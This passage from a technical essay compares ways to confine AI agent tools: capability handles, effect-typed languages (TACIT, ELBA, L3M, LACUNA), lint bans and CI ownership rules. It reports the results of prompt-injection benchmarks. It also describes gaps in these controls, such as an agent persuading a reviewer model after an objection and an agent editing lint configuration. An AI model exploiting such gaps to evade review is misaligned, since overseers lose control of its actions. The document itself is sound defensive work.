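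This matters most for developer mistakes. The colleague who added a cache file to `read_logs` never asked for a handle, so no handle could block the write. A strict handle can encourage the mistake. When the hourly refresh fails with "Handle closed", the quickest fix is to import `writeFile`, which lets the refresh run without approval.

Even without a ban, handles are useful against a misled model, because the model controls only the arguments of the call. If the tool and its libraries write only through `out`, the model can't redirect the text to another file after approval. But someone has to check that this holds for all of the tool's code, and check again after every edit.

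An in-process handle cannot constrain hostile code. *Agenra* has machine-checked proofs about its authorization decisions for calls that go through its monitor. But it separates the agent from the monitor by Python object identity, which, according to its threat model, "does not isolate arbitrary Python code". JavaScript objects in a shared Node process have the same limit. Hostile code needs its own process anyway, so its handle has to send messages to the executor.

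Tran-Truong and colleagues likewise concede that DelegateGuard controls only the events that the runtime sends to it. They recommend adding network limits so that a worker can't open its own connections.

The gap can also appear while a team is introducing handles. Semgrep proposes a transition in which servers first advertise capabilities, then accept them, and finally require them. In the middle stage, a call without a capability still gets the old, broad access. This keeps existing agents working, but until the last stage the restriction applies only to calls that include a capability. A runtime can shorten this period by converting tools one at a time and requiring a handle for each tool as soon as it is ready.

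To make the handle the only way to reach files and processes, the team has to remove tool code's direct access to the file and process libraries. Some languages let a compiler reject code that acts without a capability. In an existing TypeScript project, a lint rule against importing those libraries is probably the easiest place to start.

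## Type systems that reject tool code without a capability

TypeScript's types don't distinguish a tool that writes files from one that doesn't. `read_logs` had the same type before and after a colleague added the cache file, so the compiler accepted both versions. In some other languages, a function's type shows which effects it may have, so a tool that writes without permission doesn't compile.

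### A handle that tools can't forge or keep

Many languages can at least protect the handle itself. In this Rust version, a `WriteCap` permits writing one file, and `approved` stands for the executor's rules and prompt:

```rust
pub mod executor {
    use std::{fs, io, path::PathBuf};

    pub struct WriteCap { path: PathBuf } // only this module can see the field

    impl WriteCap {
        pub fn write(&self, text: &str) -> io::Result<()> {
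            fs::write(&self.path, text)
        }
    }

    pub fn with_file<T>(path: PathBuf, tool: impl FnOnce(&WriteCap) -> T) -> Option<T> {
        if !approved(&path) { return None; }
        Some(tool(&WriteCap { path }))
    }
}

// In a tool's own file:
let kept = executor::with_file(path, |out| out);
// error: lifetime may not live long enough
```

The field `path` is private, so only the `executor` module can create a `WriteCap`, as with a private constructor in other languages. A tool can call `with_file` with any path, but that function checks for approval before it creates the handle.

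The tool can't keep the handle either. `with_file` lends it by reference for one call, and the compiler tracks how long each reference stays valid. The last line fails to compile because it tries to return the reference. The hourly refresh that stored its handle in a global variable would also fail to compile in Rust, whereas in TypeScript nobody notices the mistake until the timer fires. A tool that hangs still needs a deadline at run time.

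But a Rust tool can also call `std::fs::write`, which takes a path and no handle. Closing that route requires capabilities to regulate every effect that matters for safety, except those that the runtime can contain. Odersky, Zhao and colleagues (2026) call this property capability completeness in *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents*, and it applies the principle of complete mediation to a programming language.

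### Putting effects in the type

Odersky and colleagues built TACIT, a server that compiles and runs the Scala code an agent writes. It relies on capture checking, an experimental feature of Scala 3 that records in a value's type which capabilities the value can reach. If `f` is a file handle, a function that writes text to it has the type `String ->{f} Unit`. A function with the type `String -> Unit` is pure, meaning that it uses no capabilities, so it can compute a result but can't write a file, start a process or send anything.

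The same record stops handles from escaping. TACIT's `requestFileSystem` lends a file-system capability to a block of code. If the block returns a function that would read a file later, that function's type includes the capability. The capability is not in scope outside the block, so the compiler rejects the code.

Casts and reflection (looking up code by name while the program runs) can hide a capability from the type checker. TACIT therefore compiles the agent's code in safe mode, which bans both and permits only library code that is also safe. Library authors can mark a module as safe when the compiler can't confirm that it is, and that module becomes part of the trusted code.

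Purity also helps with a problem that ordinary handles leave open. A handle for `reports/failures.md` can't keep a password out of the report. TACIT wraps the contents of secret files in a type called `Classified`, whose `map` method accepts only pure functions:

```scala
requestFileSystem("/home/ana/shop") {
  val out = access("/home/ana/shop/reports/failures.md")
  val key = readClassified("/home/ana/shop/secret/key.txt")
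  key.map(k => k.length)      // accepted, and the result stays wrapped
  key.map(k => out.write(k))  // rejected: the function uses `out`
}
```

If the agent prints a wrapped value, it receives only asterisks, while the user sees the text on a separate channel. To summarise a secret document, the agent can pass it to a trusted local model, which returns a wrapped summary. Timing could still leak information, because a pure function can take longer for one secret than for another.

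The types don't show that anyone approved the access. In the example above, the agent's own code chooses the folder, so an approval gate would have to sit inside `requestFileSystem`. Odersky and colleagues leave runtime checks of that kind, such as audit logging, to future work.

Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova (2026), in *Language-Based Agent Control*, use Haskell, where any function that touches the outside world has a type marked `IO`. Their system, ELBA, puts `IO` inside an opaque wrapper, a type whose constructor the library keeps to itself. The wrapper for files is called `RIO`:

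```haskell
newtype RIO a = RIO (IO a)  -- the library doesn't export this constructor

writeReport :: Path -> RIO ()
writeReport reports = writeRIO (reports // "failures.md") "3 tests failed"

saveCache :: RIO ()
saveCache = writeFile "cache.json" "{}"  -- error: expected RIO, found IO
```

`saveCache` repeats the mistake in `read_logs`, but here the compiler rejects it because `writeFile` produces an `IO` action, which code outside the library can't turn into an `RIO` action. `writeReport` compiles because `writeRIO` takes a `Path`, which is itself a capability. Tools can't make a `Path` from text, but they can use the `//` operator to narrow one they have received. The operator follows symbolic links at run time and refuses any result outside the original folder. Haskell has a few functions that make an `IO` action look like a pure value, and Safe Haskell, a restricted version of the language,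 removes them.

An opaque type can also record where data came from. In another ELBA example, the agent can add an entry to a bibliography only if the entry has the type `Trusted Bib`, and it can get an entry of that type only by fetching it from DBLP, a database of computer science papers. Across 100 tasks, none of ELBA's 925 citations had a wrong author, year or DOI, while an ordinary agent with web search got 19 of 1,002 wrong.

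In `RIO`, one `Path` permits both reading and writing, but *L3M* (Eisenach, George and colleagues, 2026) separates them. L3M is an agent runtime written in Lean 4, a programming language that can also check mathematical proofs. Its tools reach the outside world only through effect classes, interfaces that each cover one kind of access. If `read_logs` uses only the class `FsReadEffects`, it has no operation for writing, so the restriction against writing files is part of the tool's type.

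### Code that fills a gap in a running program

While TACIT gives the agent's code a fixed library, *LACUNA* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) lets it use whatever the surrounding program has in scope. A developer writes `agent[T](task)` where the program needs a value of type `T`. When execution reaches that point, a model writes Scala code to produce the value. LACUNA compiles the code as if the developer had typed it there, runs it if it passes, and otherwise returns the compiler's errors to the model for another attempt.

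The variables in scope therefore act as the agent's permissions. If the scope contains a read-only file handle and no network capability, the generated code can read the file but can't send it anywhere, even if hostile text has misled the model. This holds only with capture checking and safe mode turned on. With safe mode off, generated code can use reflection or start a process without any capability.

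LACUNA accepts or rejects each piece of code as a whole. In one example, the model writes code that subtracts 50 from a balance of 100 and then returns text where the program needs a number. The compiler finds the error before anything runs, so the balance doesn't change. Code that passes can still fail halfway, if a file is missing, for instance, and LACUNA doesn't undo what the code has already done.

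The four systems run their checks at different times and depend on different trusted parts:

| System | What the compiler checks | When | What the result depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| TACIT | Scala code from the agent | before each piece runs | the compiler, the capability library, the runtime and any local model that reads secrets |
| LACUNA | Scala code that fills a gap in a program | when execution reaches the gap | the compiler, the runtime and the developer's choice of what is in scope |
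| ELBA | the application and the agent's Haskell code | before each runs | the Haskell system and the library that defines the wrapper |
| L3M | built-in tools, and programs the agent adds | at build time, and at the agent's next start | Lean, six small C files, Linux, programs such as `git`, and the human's grant |

None of these type checks covers what an outside program does. Once TACIT lets an agent start `npm`, Scala's type system can't check what `npm` does. Odersky and colleagues recommend allowing only a short list of specific commands and also using a sandbox.

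### A network token from grant to request

L3M's network access has a token type and an effect class, shown here in simplified form:

```lean
structure NetCap where
  private mk ::
  floor : TrustFloor  -- the permitted hosts

class NetEffects (m : Type → Type) where
  fetch : NetCap → HttpRequest → m HttpResult
```

`private mk` makes the constructor private. The class has one method, and that method requires a token. Suppose a person wants an agent to read pages from the npm package registry:

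1. The person names the registry in the agent's grant, a record in Git that the agent can't write. If the agent later starts a sub-agent, L3M compares the requested grant with the parent's and refuses a wider one.
2. When the agent starts, L3M creates one token for each kind of access in the grant. The `NetCap` holds the list of hosts. A grant without network access produces no `NetCap`.
3. L3M offers the model only the tools whose effect classes those tokens cover, so an agent without a `NetCap` never sees the web-fetching tool.
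4. The model requests a page. The tool compares the address with the hosts in its token and refuses a mismatch before it sends anything.
5. The tool calls `fetch` with the token. The provider, which is the trusted code that connects an effect class to the operating system, compares the address with the token again and makes the request.

Text from a web page can persuade the model to request a different host, but it can't add that host to the token.

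An agent can also write new tools for itself as Lean programs. Each program's type lists the effect classes it uses, and the program runs with the tokens the agent already has. Compiling untrusted Lean is risky because Lean source can run code during compilation. L3M checks the form of the source before compiling it, and accepts only a single expression without the features that let code run at that stage.

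### What L3M proves

Eisenach and colleagues state what each guarantee rests on. Most are theorems about a particular check in the code that runs.

| Guarantee | Basis | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| A file path can't climb out of the agent's folders | theorem | covers the text of the path; L3M checks symbolic links at run time |
| A sub-agent starts with no more authority than its parent, and no agent can grant itself more | theorem | a human can widen a grant later |
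| L3M creates tokens only for access that the grant includes | theorem | doesn't cover forged tokens |
| Tools can't forge tokens | build check | "enforced by the build, not proved" |
| A group of sub-agents can't exceed the budget of the agent at its root | theorem | covers one batch of loans |
| A program the agent adds uses only permitted parts of Lean | theorem | covers the parts it names directly |
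| L3M always reviews a call that it can neither undo nor confine | theorem | holds under the default review setting |
| L3M can restore a file it has changed | theorem with a named assumption | assumes that Git returns the bytes it stored |
| A container step that handles private data has no network access | theorem about the plan, with a named assumption | assumes that the container software follows the plan |

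A theorem about which tokens L3M creates is little use if a tool can forge its own. To prevent forgery, L3M relies on a linter that runs in every build and rejects any token created outside its own module. An error in that linter could let a forged token through even if every proof is correct.

The named assumptions are statements about the outside world that a theorem depends on. They appear in the theorem itself, so a reader can see what would make the result fail.

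The proofs also showed that a sub-agent just one level down can have authority beyond the grant stored for the agent at the top of the tree, because it also receives access to its parent's own Git branches, which the stored grant doesn't list. The theorem's limit on a sub-agent's authority therefore includes those branches as well as the stored grant.

Eisenach and colleagues argue that the separate checks together confine an agent for a whole session, but they don't prove it. They also don't prove that L3M can load a malicious Lean program without the program affecting the machine, so hostile code still needs a sandbox.

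Zhou and colleagues prove more generally that, under ELBA's approach, any property the host language's type system guarantees for ordinary programs also holds for programs that call agents, provided that the agents' code passes the type checker before it runs. The proof assumes the original guarantee holds, so it doesn't cover bugs in the Haskell compiler or in the library that defines `RIO`.

### When an action needs review

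L3M uses a tool's effect classes, not its author's judgment, to determine whether the tool needs approval. Each class has an undo ceiling, the most that L3M can guarantee to reverse, and a tool gets the weakest ceiling among its classes. If tokens limit every class the tool uses, L3M may lower the tier, because a human has already approved those limits.

| Undo ceiling | Tier | Tier if tokens limit every effect |
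|---|---|---|
| Read-only: nothing to undo | jail | jail |
| Reversible: L3M can restore the earlier state | tame | tame |
| Agent-reversible: L3M can restore the agent's own state, but others may have seen the change | feral | tame |
| Irreversible | wild | tame |

In the example agent, `write_report` would be tame, because L3M saves a file's old contents before changing it. A push to an approved Git server is also tame, although nobody can undo it. As a shell command, `run_tests` would be wild, and L3M reviews every such call by default. A tool's author may declare a weaker ceiling than the classes allow, but L3M will not start if the author declares a stronger one. This prevents the outdated label that let `read_logs` write without a prompt.

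Still, these limits have the same gap as DelegateGuard's permissions, because an agent that can read a password can push it to an approved server without L3M reviewing it. A team that wants to read each message before it is sent would have to turn on L3M's setting that reviews every call.

Another model reviews the call, usually without involving a person. It reads the call and the agent's reason for it, and answers "safe" or "wild". The agent can then go ahead with a safe call, choose another method or withdraw. If the agent insists on a wild call, it sends the reviewer a defence, and a person decides only if the two still disagree. If nobody is available, L3M rejects the call by default.

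In tests on coding tasks, the reviewer initially called about two thirds of shell commands safe. After an objection, about nine in ten second rounds ended with "safe". Only 2.4% of reviewed calls would have gone to a person for a decision. The reviewer may have been too cautious at first, or the agent may have persuaded it too easily. The tasks contained no attacks, so we can't tell which from these figures. Eisenach and colleagues treat the tokens as the security boundary and the review as an extra precaution.

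### Results under attack

Odersky and colleagues tested TACIT on a Scala project with a folder of secrets. They paired each of 12 ordinary tasks with 10 hidden instructions and added 11 requests that were malicious from the start, for a total of 131 trials per model. Without the `Classified` wrapper, Claude Sonnet 4.6 leaked secrets in two trials and MiniMax M2.5 in 11. With it, neither model leaked any. That follows largely from the design, since the wrapper keeps plain secrets out of the agent's output, which is where the test looked for them. The more useful finding is that the wrapper didn't lower completion rates on the ordinary tasks. Sonnet completed 99.2% of them with the wrapper and 83.3% without it, while MiniMax completed 90.0% with it and 88.3% without it.

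ELBA's test used the Slack tasks from AgentDojo, a benchmark that plants hostile instructions in the data an agent reads. All four models resisted all 105 attacks even with ELBA's policies turned off, so the standard test couldn't show whether the policies helped. Zhou and colleagues then simulated the worst case by replacing a sub-agent's whole prompt with the attacker's instructions. Every model resisted all 735 of these attacks with the policies on, compared with between 425 and 621 with them off.

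In the 2,940 policy runs, AgentDojo's scoring counted 29 attacks as successful because the agent had opened a certain web address. Zhou and colleagues checked all 29 by hand and found no policy violations. The refusals came from LIO, an existing Haskell library that labels data by its source and checks the labels at run time. The type checker's role was to stop generated code from bypassing LIO.

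Across AgentDojo's four sets of tasks, seven of 949 attacks against LACUNA succeeded with Gemini 2.5 Pro and one with o4-mini. Zhao and colleagues note that type checking can't stop a misled model from misusing a capability that its task needs.

### Effects on ordinary work

The four systems had very different effects on how many tasks agents completed. τ²-bench, like τ-bench, tests agents on customer service conversations, and SWE-bench Lite consists of 300 reported software bugs.

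| System and tasks | Without the restriction | With it |
|---|---|---|
| TACIT, τ²-bench, three models in two domains | 43.8–75.1% | 45.2–77.5% |
| TACIT, SWE-bench Lite | 43.3% | 41.7% |
| LACUNA, τ²-bench, 392 tasks, DeepSeek V4 Flash | 90.0% | 76.0% |
| ELBA, AgentDojo Slack, 21 tasks, four models | 14–18 tasks | 8–10 tasks |
| L3M, Terminal-Bench, 37 tasks, Claude Opus 5 | 41.7% | 27.0% |

TACIT's results suggest that writing typed code needn't reduce success. Every model did slightly better on τ²-bench with typed code than with ordinary tool calls, perhaps because the types and compiler errors gave clearer feedback. On SWE-bench Lite, typed code did worse by five bugs.

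LACUNA's abstract calls its τ²-bench result "on par" with ordinary tool calls, which is hard to reconcile with a 14-point gap. The gap was 22 points on the retail tasks. The compiler rejected 22.4% of the code DeepSeek wrote for those tasks, whereas at most 1.57% of the code in TACIT's retail tests needed another attempt. The studies used different models, so these rates don't show how much of the difference comes from LACUNA itself. On the telecom tasks, LACUNA's compiler rejected 89% of the code written by the weaker Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite.

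LACUNA with DeepSeek correctly answered 27.1% of the difficult research questions in BrowseComp-Plus, and the compiler rejected 8.6% of the code. Zhao and colleagues attribute the higher rejection rate on the retail tasks to code that has to combine earlier conversation, tool results and company policy. They also conclude from the BrowseComp-Plus results that type checking does not reduce accuracy, but on that benchmark they compared different models only within LACUNA and did not include an ordinary agent.

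ELBA's losses come mainly from its policies, which lower an agent's permissions to those of the data's source once it has read untrusted data. This blocks some legitimate work. CaMeL, an earlier system that has the model write its whole program before reading any data, completed only four to six of the same 21 tasks under its own policies. ELBA took about three times as long as CaMeL, mostly because it calls the model again as data arrives.

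For L3M, the table compares agents with and without a shell. Eisenach and colleagues say the agent without a shell solved about two thirds as many tasks as the agent with one, counting a task as solved if any of three attempts passed. Counting each attempt separately, the agent passed 18 times without the shell and 34 times with it, a ratio of just over half. Letting the agent write its own tools helped a little, since the score without them was 24.3%.

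Claude Code, with its permission checks turned off, solved 59.5% of the same tasks. Eisenach and colleagues attribute the gap to L3M's lack of tuning, but Claude Code's shell also had network access, which L3M's sandboxed shell lacks. Adding review to L3M's shell calls did not clearly change the success rate, but it required roughly 85% more model calls and 50% more tokens.

### The cost of rewriting tools

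TACIT requires the smallest change to an existing agent. The agent can stay in TypeScript because it sends its Scala code to TACIT through the Model Context Protocol. The reusable library is about 1,000 lines. Each τ²-bench domain needed a few hundred more lines to describe its tools as typed functions, about as many as the JSON descriptions they replaced.

Those descriptions don't let the compiler check the tools' own code, however. Suppose a Scala function `readLogs` just calls the existing TypeScript tool. The compiler then checks how the agent uses `readLogs`, but not whether the tool saves a cache file. To catch that, the team has to rewrite the tool's body in Scala's safe mode.

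The other systems require more. LACUNA needs a host program in Scala and an extension to the Scala compiler. ELBA's guarantee covers the whole application only if all of it is written in Haskell. For the AgentDojo tests, Zhou and colleagues had to connect ELBA to tools written in Python, which Haskell's compiler doesn't check. L3M is an entire runtime written in Lean, which few application developers know.

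A rewrite in another language is easiest to justify for an agent that writes and runs its own code, because no person reviews that code before it runs. Only developers change `write_report` and `read_logs`, so a team can check their source before merging it and keep its current language.

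## Lint rules that forbid direct file and process access

A linter reads source code and reports patterns that a team has forbidden. In the example agent, it can reject the cache file in `read_logs` before anyone merges the change, which blocks direct disk access that capability handles don't prevent. The tools stay in TypeScript, and most of the work is configuration.

A linter can search for words, read import statements, work out which function each name refers to, follow calls from one function to another, or inspect the compiler's output. The later methods in this list catch more mistakes and usually take more effort to set up.

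### From word searches to resolved names

React Doctor, a checker for JavaScript projects, has a rule called *agent-tool-capability-risk* that checks agent tools by searching for words. It applies to files that are in an `agents`, `tools` or `mcp` folder, or that have "agent", "tool" or "mcp" in their name. It warns if the file creates a tool, with a call such as `createTool(`, and also contains a word such as `exec`, `readFile`, `fetch` or `sandbox` anywhere outside the comments.

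The rule searches for words, so it can flag safe code. A file gets a warning if it defines a harmless tool and also contains an unrelated function that calls `fetch`. So does a tool that already checks its arguments against a list. The documentation describes both as false positives and supplies a prompt for deciding whether a warning is real. The rule can also miss real problems. The example agent keeps its tools as plain objects in a `Map`, without a `createTool(` call, so `read_logs` could write its cache file and get no warning. A word search is useful for finding places to look in an unfamiliar codebase, but is a poor condition for merging code.

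An import ban checks the parsed program, so it doesn't flag a variable whose name contains the name of a banned module. In ESLint, a widely used JavaScript linter, the *no-restricted-imports* rule compares the module name in each `import` statement with a list of banned modules. It also checks re-export statements, so a helper file can't pass `fs` on to the tools.

A `paths` entry in this rule has to match the whole module name, so an entry for `fs` doesn't cover `node:fs/promises`, which the first version of `write_report` imported. A `patterns` entry can cover every form of the name with one regular expression. ESLint can also ban individual functions within a module, for example to ban `writeFile` but allow `readFile`. Those bans don't apply to TypeScript's older `import fs = require("fs")` form, but a ban on the whole module does.

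The ESLint rule covers only static imports. Biome, another JavaScript linter, has an equivalent rule, *noRestrictedImports*, that also reports `import()` and `require()` calls that name a forbidden module.

Import bans don't suit every language. Rust code can call `std::fs::write` by its full name without importing anything. Clippy, Rust's standard linter, has a rule for this that compares functions instead of spellings. Rust's *disallowed methods*, the source code of the rule, shows how it works:

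1. The team lists the full paths of the banned functions in a file called `clippy.toml`. Clippy looks up each path and stores the compiler's internal identifier for that function. A mistyped path causes an error unless the team has told Clippy to ignore invalid paths, so a typo doesn't silently turn off a ban.
2. The compiler works out the names and types in the program. Clippy then goes through every expression. For a function name, it finds the identifier that the name refers to, and for a method call, it finds the method that the type checker chose.
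3. If the identifier is on the list, Clippy reports the call, along with the team's reason and suggested replacement.

A developer who imports `std::fs::write` under the name `save` still gets a warning, because both names lead to the same identifier.

Ruff, a Python linter made by the company Astral, has a rule that covers both importing a module and using a banned member of it. Astral's *banned-api (TID251)* mentions security policy as one reason to use it. In a Python version of the example agent, part of the configuration could look like this:

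```toml
[tool.ruff.lint]
extend-select = ["TID251"]

[tool.ruff.lint.flake8-tidy-imports.banned-api]
"subprocess".msg = "Return a start request; executor.perform() runs it."
"shutil".msg = "Return a write request; executor.perform() runs it."
"os.system".msg = "Return a start request; executor.perform() runs it."
```

Python's built-in `open` function needs no import, so the team would need a separate check for it.

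### Bans in existing Rust projects

Several Rust projects ban direct file or process calls, mostly for reasons other than security. The code editor Zed forbids the `spawn`, `output` and `status` methods of `std::process::Command` because, according to its *clippy.toml*, they can block the current thread for an unknown time. The suggested replacements, from the smol library, also start processes, so the rule changes how code starts a process without limiting which code may do so. An agent runtime could use the same three entries, but the replacement would have to be a function in the executor.

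The lint configuration for rust-analyzer, a tool that gives editors information about Rust code, bans the constructor `Command::new` and directs developers to a wrapper that makes the caller choose a working directory. A similar wrapper would be useful in an agent's executor, since the working directory determines what `npm test` runs.

Of these cases, ty, Astral's type checker for Python, is the closest to an approval boundary. Its code should reach files through an interface called `System`, partly so that an editor can supply unsaved text in place of the version on disk. In August 2025, Reiser's *Disallow std::env and io methods in most ty crates* banned the most common direct calls, with a message for each that names the `System` method to use. Clippy immediately found a place where ty read a file directly by mistake. That is only one example, but it is the same kind of mistake as the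 cache file in `read_logs`, and ty's developers had good reason to avoid it.

A lint rule that bans individual functions misses any function left off its list. Maturin, a tool that packages Rust code for Python, has a *clippy.toml* that bans the types `File` and `OpenOptions` as well as individual functions. Code that opens a file through either type breaks the rule even if nobody listed the method it calls.

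### Following calls and reading compiled code

Suppose `read_logs` calls `saveCache`, which writes the file. A rule that checks only the tool's own source would miss the write. Call-graph analysis would find it because it follows the call.

Google's Capslock does this for Go programs. It builds a graph linking each function to every function it might call, then looks for paths to privileged standard library functions, such as those that open files, start processes or use the network. Capslock's *Know what your dependencies can do* calls these powers "capabilities", but they are abilities the code already has, not handles it has been granted.

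The graph can contain calls that never happen. Google's *Caveats* gives the example of a function that reads a file only if one of its parameters is true. Capslock assumes that every block of code might run, so it reports file access for all the function's callers, including any that always pass false.

When tools use capability handles, a complete call graph shows that even a correct tool can write files, because `write_report` calls `out.write`, which calls `perform`, which writes the file. A more useful test removes the trusted modules from the graph and looks for any remaining path from a tool to a file or process function. If there isn't one, every side effect in the graph goes through the executor. The test can miss calls that the program chooses at run time, since the graph may not include them.

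An analysis can also read what the compiler produces. Lean's compiler first elaborates the source, resolving names, expanding macros and filling in whatever the programmer left implicit. L3M's sealing linter reads this elaborated code, so an alias or a re-export can't hide a call from it.

The linter stops tools from forging tokens and also restricts direct access to the operating system. Only modules on a short, named list, which Eisenach and colleagues call the ring, may touch the operating system. Outside the ring, the linter rejects file writes, process starts and reads of environment variables, so a tool that writes directly to the system's password file doesn't compile. It also rejects tokens that code creates indirectly, for example through a default value that the compiler supplies. Eisenach and colleagues don't claim that this proves code outside the ring has no side effects.

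A Java version of Capslock analyses compiled bytecode, so it can check packages without their source. An experimental Rust version reads an intermediate form that the compiler produces. According to Alpha-Omega, an open-source security project that funds it, the tool gets that form by running a normal build with one extra compiler option.

### A rule set for the example agent

For the team's own TypeScript code, a ban across the whole source folder can replace most of what a call graph would provide. If only trusted modules can import `fs`, `saveCache` fails the check in any other module, and no one has to trace which tools call it.

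The configuration below is for a project with tools in `src/tools` and two files in `src/executor` that perform side effects and write the log. The shared types are in `src/types.ts`, and `report-formatter` stands for the formatting library.

```js
// eslint.boundary.js
import tseslint from "typescript-eslint";

const trusted = ["src/executor/perform.ts", "src/executor/log.ts"];

const fileApi = "(node:)?(fs(/promises)?|sqlite)";
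const processApi = "(node:)?(child_process|cluster|worker_threads)";
const toolImports =
  "\\./[\\w-]+\\.js|\\.\\./types\\.js|node:path|report-formatter";

const effects = [
  { regex: `^${fileApi}$`,
    message: "Return a read or write request from plan(). " +
      "The executor's perform() carries it out." },
  { regex: `^${processApi}$`,
    message: "Return a start request from plan(). " +
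      "The executor's perform() carries it out." },
];
const unlisted = {
  regex: `^(?!(${fileApi}|${processApi}|${toolImports})$)`,
  message: "Tools may import only listed modules. " +
    "Ask the runtime owners to review this one.",
};
const loaders = ["require", "eval", "Function"];
const powers = ["process", "fetch", "WebSocket", "global", "globalThis"];

const ban = (patterns, globals) => ({
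  "no-restricted-imports": ["error", { patterns }],
  "no-restricted-globals": ["error", ...globals],
  "no-restricted-syntax": ["error", {
    selector: "ImportExpression",
    message: "Use a static import, so that the linter can check the name.",
  }],
});
const code = "**/*.?([cm])[jt]s?(x)"; // JavaScript and TypeScript files

export default [
  {
    files: [`src/${code}`],
    ignores: trusted,
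    languageOptions: { parser: tseslint.parser },
    rules: ban(effects, loaders),
  },
  {
    files: [`src/tools/${code}`],
    rules: ban([...effects, unlisted], [...loaders, ...powers]),
  },
];
```

The first entry in the exported list applies to everything under `src` except the trusted modules. It bans file and process libraries, along with functions that load or create code at run time. `sqlite` is on the file list because a database library can create files without using `fs`.

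The entry for `src/tools` is stricter. A tool may import only other files in its own folder, the shared types, `node:path` and the formatting library. The linter therefore rejects newly installed packages and any modules that later versions of Node add. A list of banned modules alone would allow both until someone added them to it.

The tools also can't import `perform`, which would let them act without approval. Other parts of the runtime, such as hooks, need a similar restriction. The *import/no-restricted-paths* rule checks imports between folders. The team could set `target` to `src/hooks` and `from` to `src/executor`, and list `execute.ts` under `except`. Hooks could then call `execute`, which runs the approval check, but not `perform`.

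Node code can use `fetch` to send network requests and `process` to access much of the runtime without importing either, so the tools entry bans both as global names. If two entries set the same rule for a file, ESLint uses the options from the later one. The tools entry therefore has to repeat the general bans.

ESLint adds the custom message to its own error, so a developer who imports `writeFile` after a stored handle stops working can see which request to return instead. Without the message, the developer is more likely to ask for an exemption.

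### Making the rules binding

A developer can ignore a warning in an editor, so the check has to run in continuous integration, the automatic build and tests that run on every proposed change. The repository should refuse to merge a change until this job passes:

```yaml
- run: npx eslint --config eslint.boundary.js --no-inline-config src
- run: node --test "lint-tests/*.ts"
```

The second line runs tests of the rules themselves.

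Most linters let developers switch off a rule with a comment. The `--no-inline-config` option makes ESLint ignore such comments. If the team keeps the boundary rules in their own file, it can apply this option to them alone and still let developers suppress style rules.

In Rust, the tools can have their own crate, the unit that the Rust compiler builds, with this line at the top:

```rust
#![forbid(clippy::disallowed_methods, clippy::disallowed_types)]
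```

Clippy's rule only warns unless the team changes its level. Unlike `deny`, `forbid` prevents code further down from allowing the calls again. Astral tells Ruff's contributors to treat Clippy's warnings as errors before opening a pull request. The separate crate is useful because a crate can't add to the configuration of the project around it, only use that configuration or replace all of it. Reiser deals with this by listing the banned functions once for the whole project, turning the rule off by default and turning it on in the crates that need it.

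Reiser advises handling false positives in ty by adding an `allow` and moving on, since the aim is to catch accidents. That is sensible when an unwanted file read causes a wrong result in an editor. In an agent runtime, the same exemption lets code write without approval, so someone responsible for the approval gate should agree to it.

Electron, a framework for building desktop apps with web technology, shows how exemptions to lint rules arise. In June 2026, *Don't import from ../lib in API tests* (dsanders11, 2026) used an import rule to stop Electron's API tests from depending on internal code. The change fixed a few violations but left the import of an object named `roleList` because there was no clear way to remove it. The developer disabled the rule for that import and applied it only to the API tests, since other tests had good reasons to use internal functions.

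This is a reasonable compromise for Electron, and the remaining exception is easy to find. An agent runtime may need an exception too, but it should go in the `trusted` list rather than in a comment beside the import, so that a reviewer can see every exemption in one place. By Anderson's standard, each file on that list is part of the approval gate, so if only one import in a file needs an exemption, it should first be moved into a small module of its own.

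The list needs an owner. On GitHub, a `CODEOWNERS` file names the people responsible for each path, and the repository can require their approval for changes:

```text
/eslint.boundary.js         @shop/runtime-owners
/eslint-suppressions.json   @shop/runtime-owners
/lint-tests/                @shop/runtime-owners
/src/executor/              @shop/runtime-owners
/.github/                   @shop/runtime-owners
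```

The list includes `eslint-suppressions.json` because ESLint can store accepted violations there, and the option that ignores comments doesn't affect that file. It includes `.github` because that directory contains the job that runs the check. Owner review matters even more when a coding agent works on the runtime's own repository, because the agent can edit the configuration as easily as the tools.

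A lint rule can stop working without any visible sign. Someone may mistype a pattern or change an option in an upgrade, and the job still passes because the linter reports nothing. The team can guard against this with short samples that must fail:

```ts
import { test } from "node:test";
import assert from "node:assert/strict";
import { ESLint } from "eslint";

const eslint = new ESLint({
  overrideConfigFile: "eslint.boundary.js",
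  allowInlineConfig: false,
});

async function brokenRules(code: string) {
  const [result] = await eslint.lintText(code, {
    filePath: "src/tools/sample.ts",
  });
  return result.messages.map((m) => m.ruleId);
}

const fileImport = `import { writeFile } from "node:fs/promises";`;
const mustFail = [
  [fileImport, "no-restricted-imports"],
  [`// eslint-disable-next-line\n${fileImport}`, "no-restricted-imports"],
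  [`import { execFile } from "node:child_process";`, "no-restricted-imports"],
  [`import x from "unreviewed-package";`, "no-restricted-imports"],
  [`await import("./format.js");`, "no-restricted-syntax"],
  [`fetch("https://example.com");`, "no-restricted-globals"],
];
for (const [code, rule] of mustFail) {
  test(code, async () => assert.deepEqual(await brokenRules(code), [rule]));
}

test("a permitted import passes", async () => {
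  assert.deepEqual(await brokenRules(`import { join } from "node:path";`), []);
});
```

ESLint treats each sample as if it were a file in `src/tools`, so the repository doesn't need to contain any forbidden code. The sample with a disabling comment checks that such comments can't turn the rules off. The sample with a permitted import catches a broken configuration that rejects everything, which would pass all the other tests.

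These tests would pass even if the team moved the real tools to another folder. The general ban would still apply under `src`, but the stricter list would not. A further test could check that every tool in the runtime's `Map` comes from `src/tools`.

### What the rules miss

SoundGate, the admission gate from *Stop Means Stop*, comes with a linter that reports direct calls made outside the gate's wrapper to functions the team has registered as having side effects, such as one that charges a card. Khan describes it as a "best-effort" check, which makes accidental bypasses less likely but misses functions chosen at run time and calls inside third-party packages.

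Registration adds another gap, because the linter can't protect a function that nobody registered. A ban on the underlying library covers new functions automatically. Khan's method suits services that code calls through ordinary functions when there is no single library to ban, such as a company's own payment client. The example agent could use both methods.

Even a careful rule set has four kinds of blind spot:

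- **Dynamic calls** select a module or function by a value that exists only at run time, so the configuration bans the loading functions themselves.
- **Third-party packages** make their own file and process calls, so the team should review each package on the import list and limit what it can do at run time.
- **Native code** can call the operating system without using JavaScript's libraries, so the tools should run in a process that refuses to load it.
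- **Commands and code that the model writes** don't exist when the linter runs, so the runtime has to check such code before loading it and confine any process it starts.

L3M runs both checks on code that agents write. When an agent adds a Lean program to its own tools, L3M examines every function and value the program depends on and rejects unsafe or native code. It compiles the program with a vocabulary that includes no way to create a token or to access input and output directly. According to Eisenach and colleagues, L3M also refuses a whole plugin (a bundle of such programs) if one program fails.

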